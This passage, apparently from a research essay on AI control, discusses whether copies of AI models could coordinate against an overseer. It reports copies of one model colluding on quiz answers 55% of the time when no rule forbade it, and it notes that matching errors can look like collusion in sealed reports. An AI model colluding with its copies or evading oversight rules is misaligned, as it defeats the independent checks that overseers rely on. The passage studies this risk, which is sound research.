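Scheming agents might also coordinate better, because they would not feel bound by the overseer's rules. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never shared quiz answers when a rule prohibited it, but they colluded 55% of the time without the rule. They could coordinate but had obeyed the rule, so the rate without it is a better guide to what disobedient copies of that model could do. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost never colluded with or without the rule, but they also rarely used the shared space, so their results do not show whether they could have coordinated.

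The objection is weaker against the findings on default salience, because copies make matching choices even when they have no reason to. When any valid answer earned the same reward, all 16 models that Ballestero and colleagues tested gave matching answers more often than people did. A shared aim would also give copies a reason to match.

The same tendency makes innocent errors look like collusion. If two copies separately approve the same faulty program, they may be scheming or may have missed the same fault, and their sealed reports would look identical either way. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to give some copies a secret aim that the overseer opposes and compare their sealed reports with those of copies without one, which none of these experiments did.
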